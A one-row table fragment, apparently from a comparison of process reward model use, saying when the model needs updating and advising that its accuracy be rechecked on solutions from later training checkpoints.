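| Updating | Needed when the developer changes the policy or the kind of problem | Often needed during the run, because the policy keeps changing | Recheck the PRM's accuracy on fresh solutions from later checkpoints |
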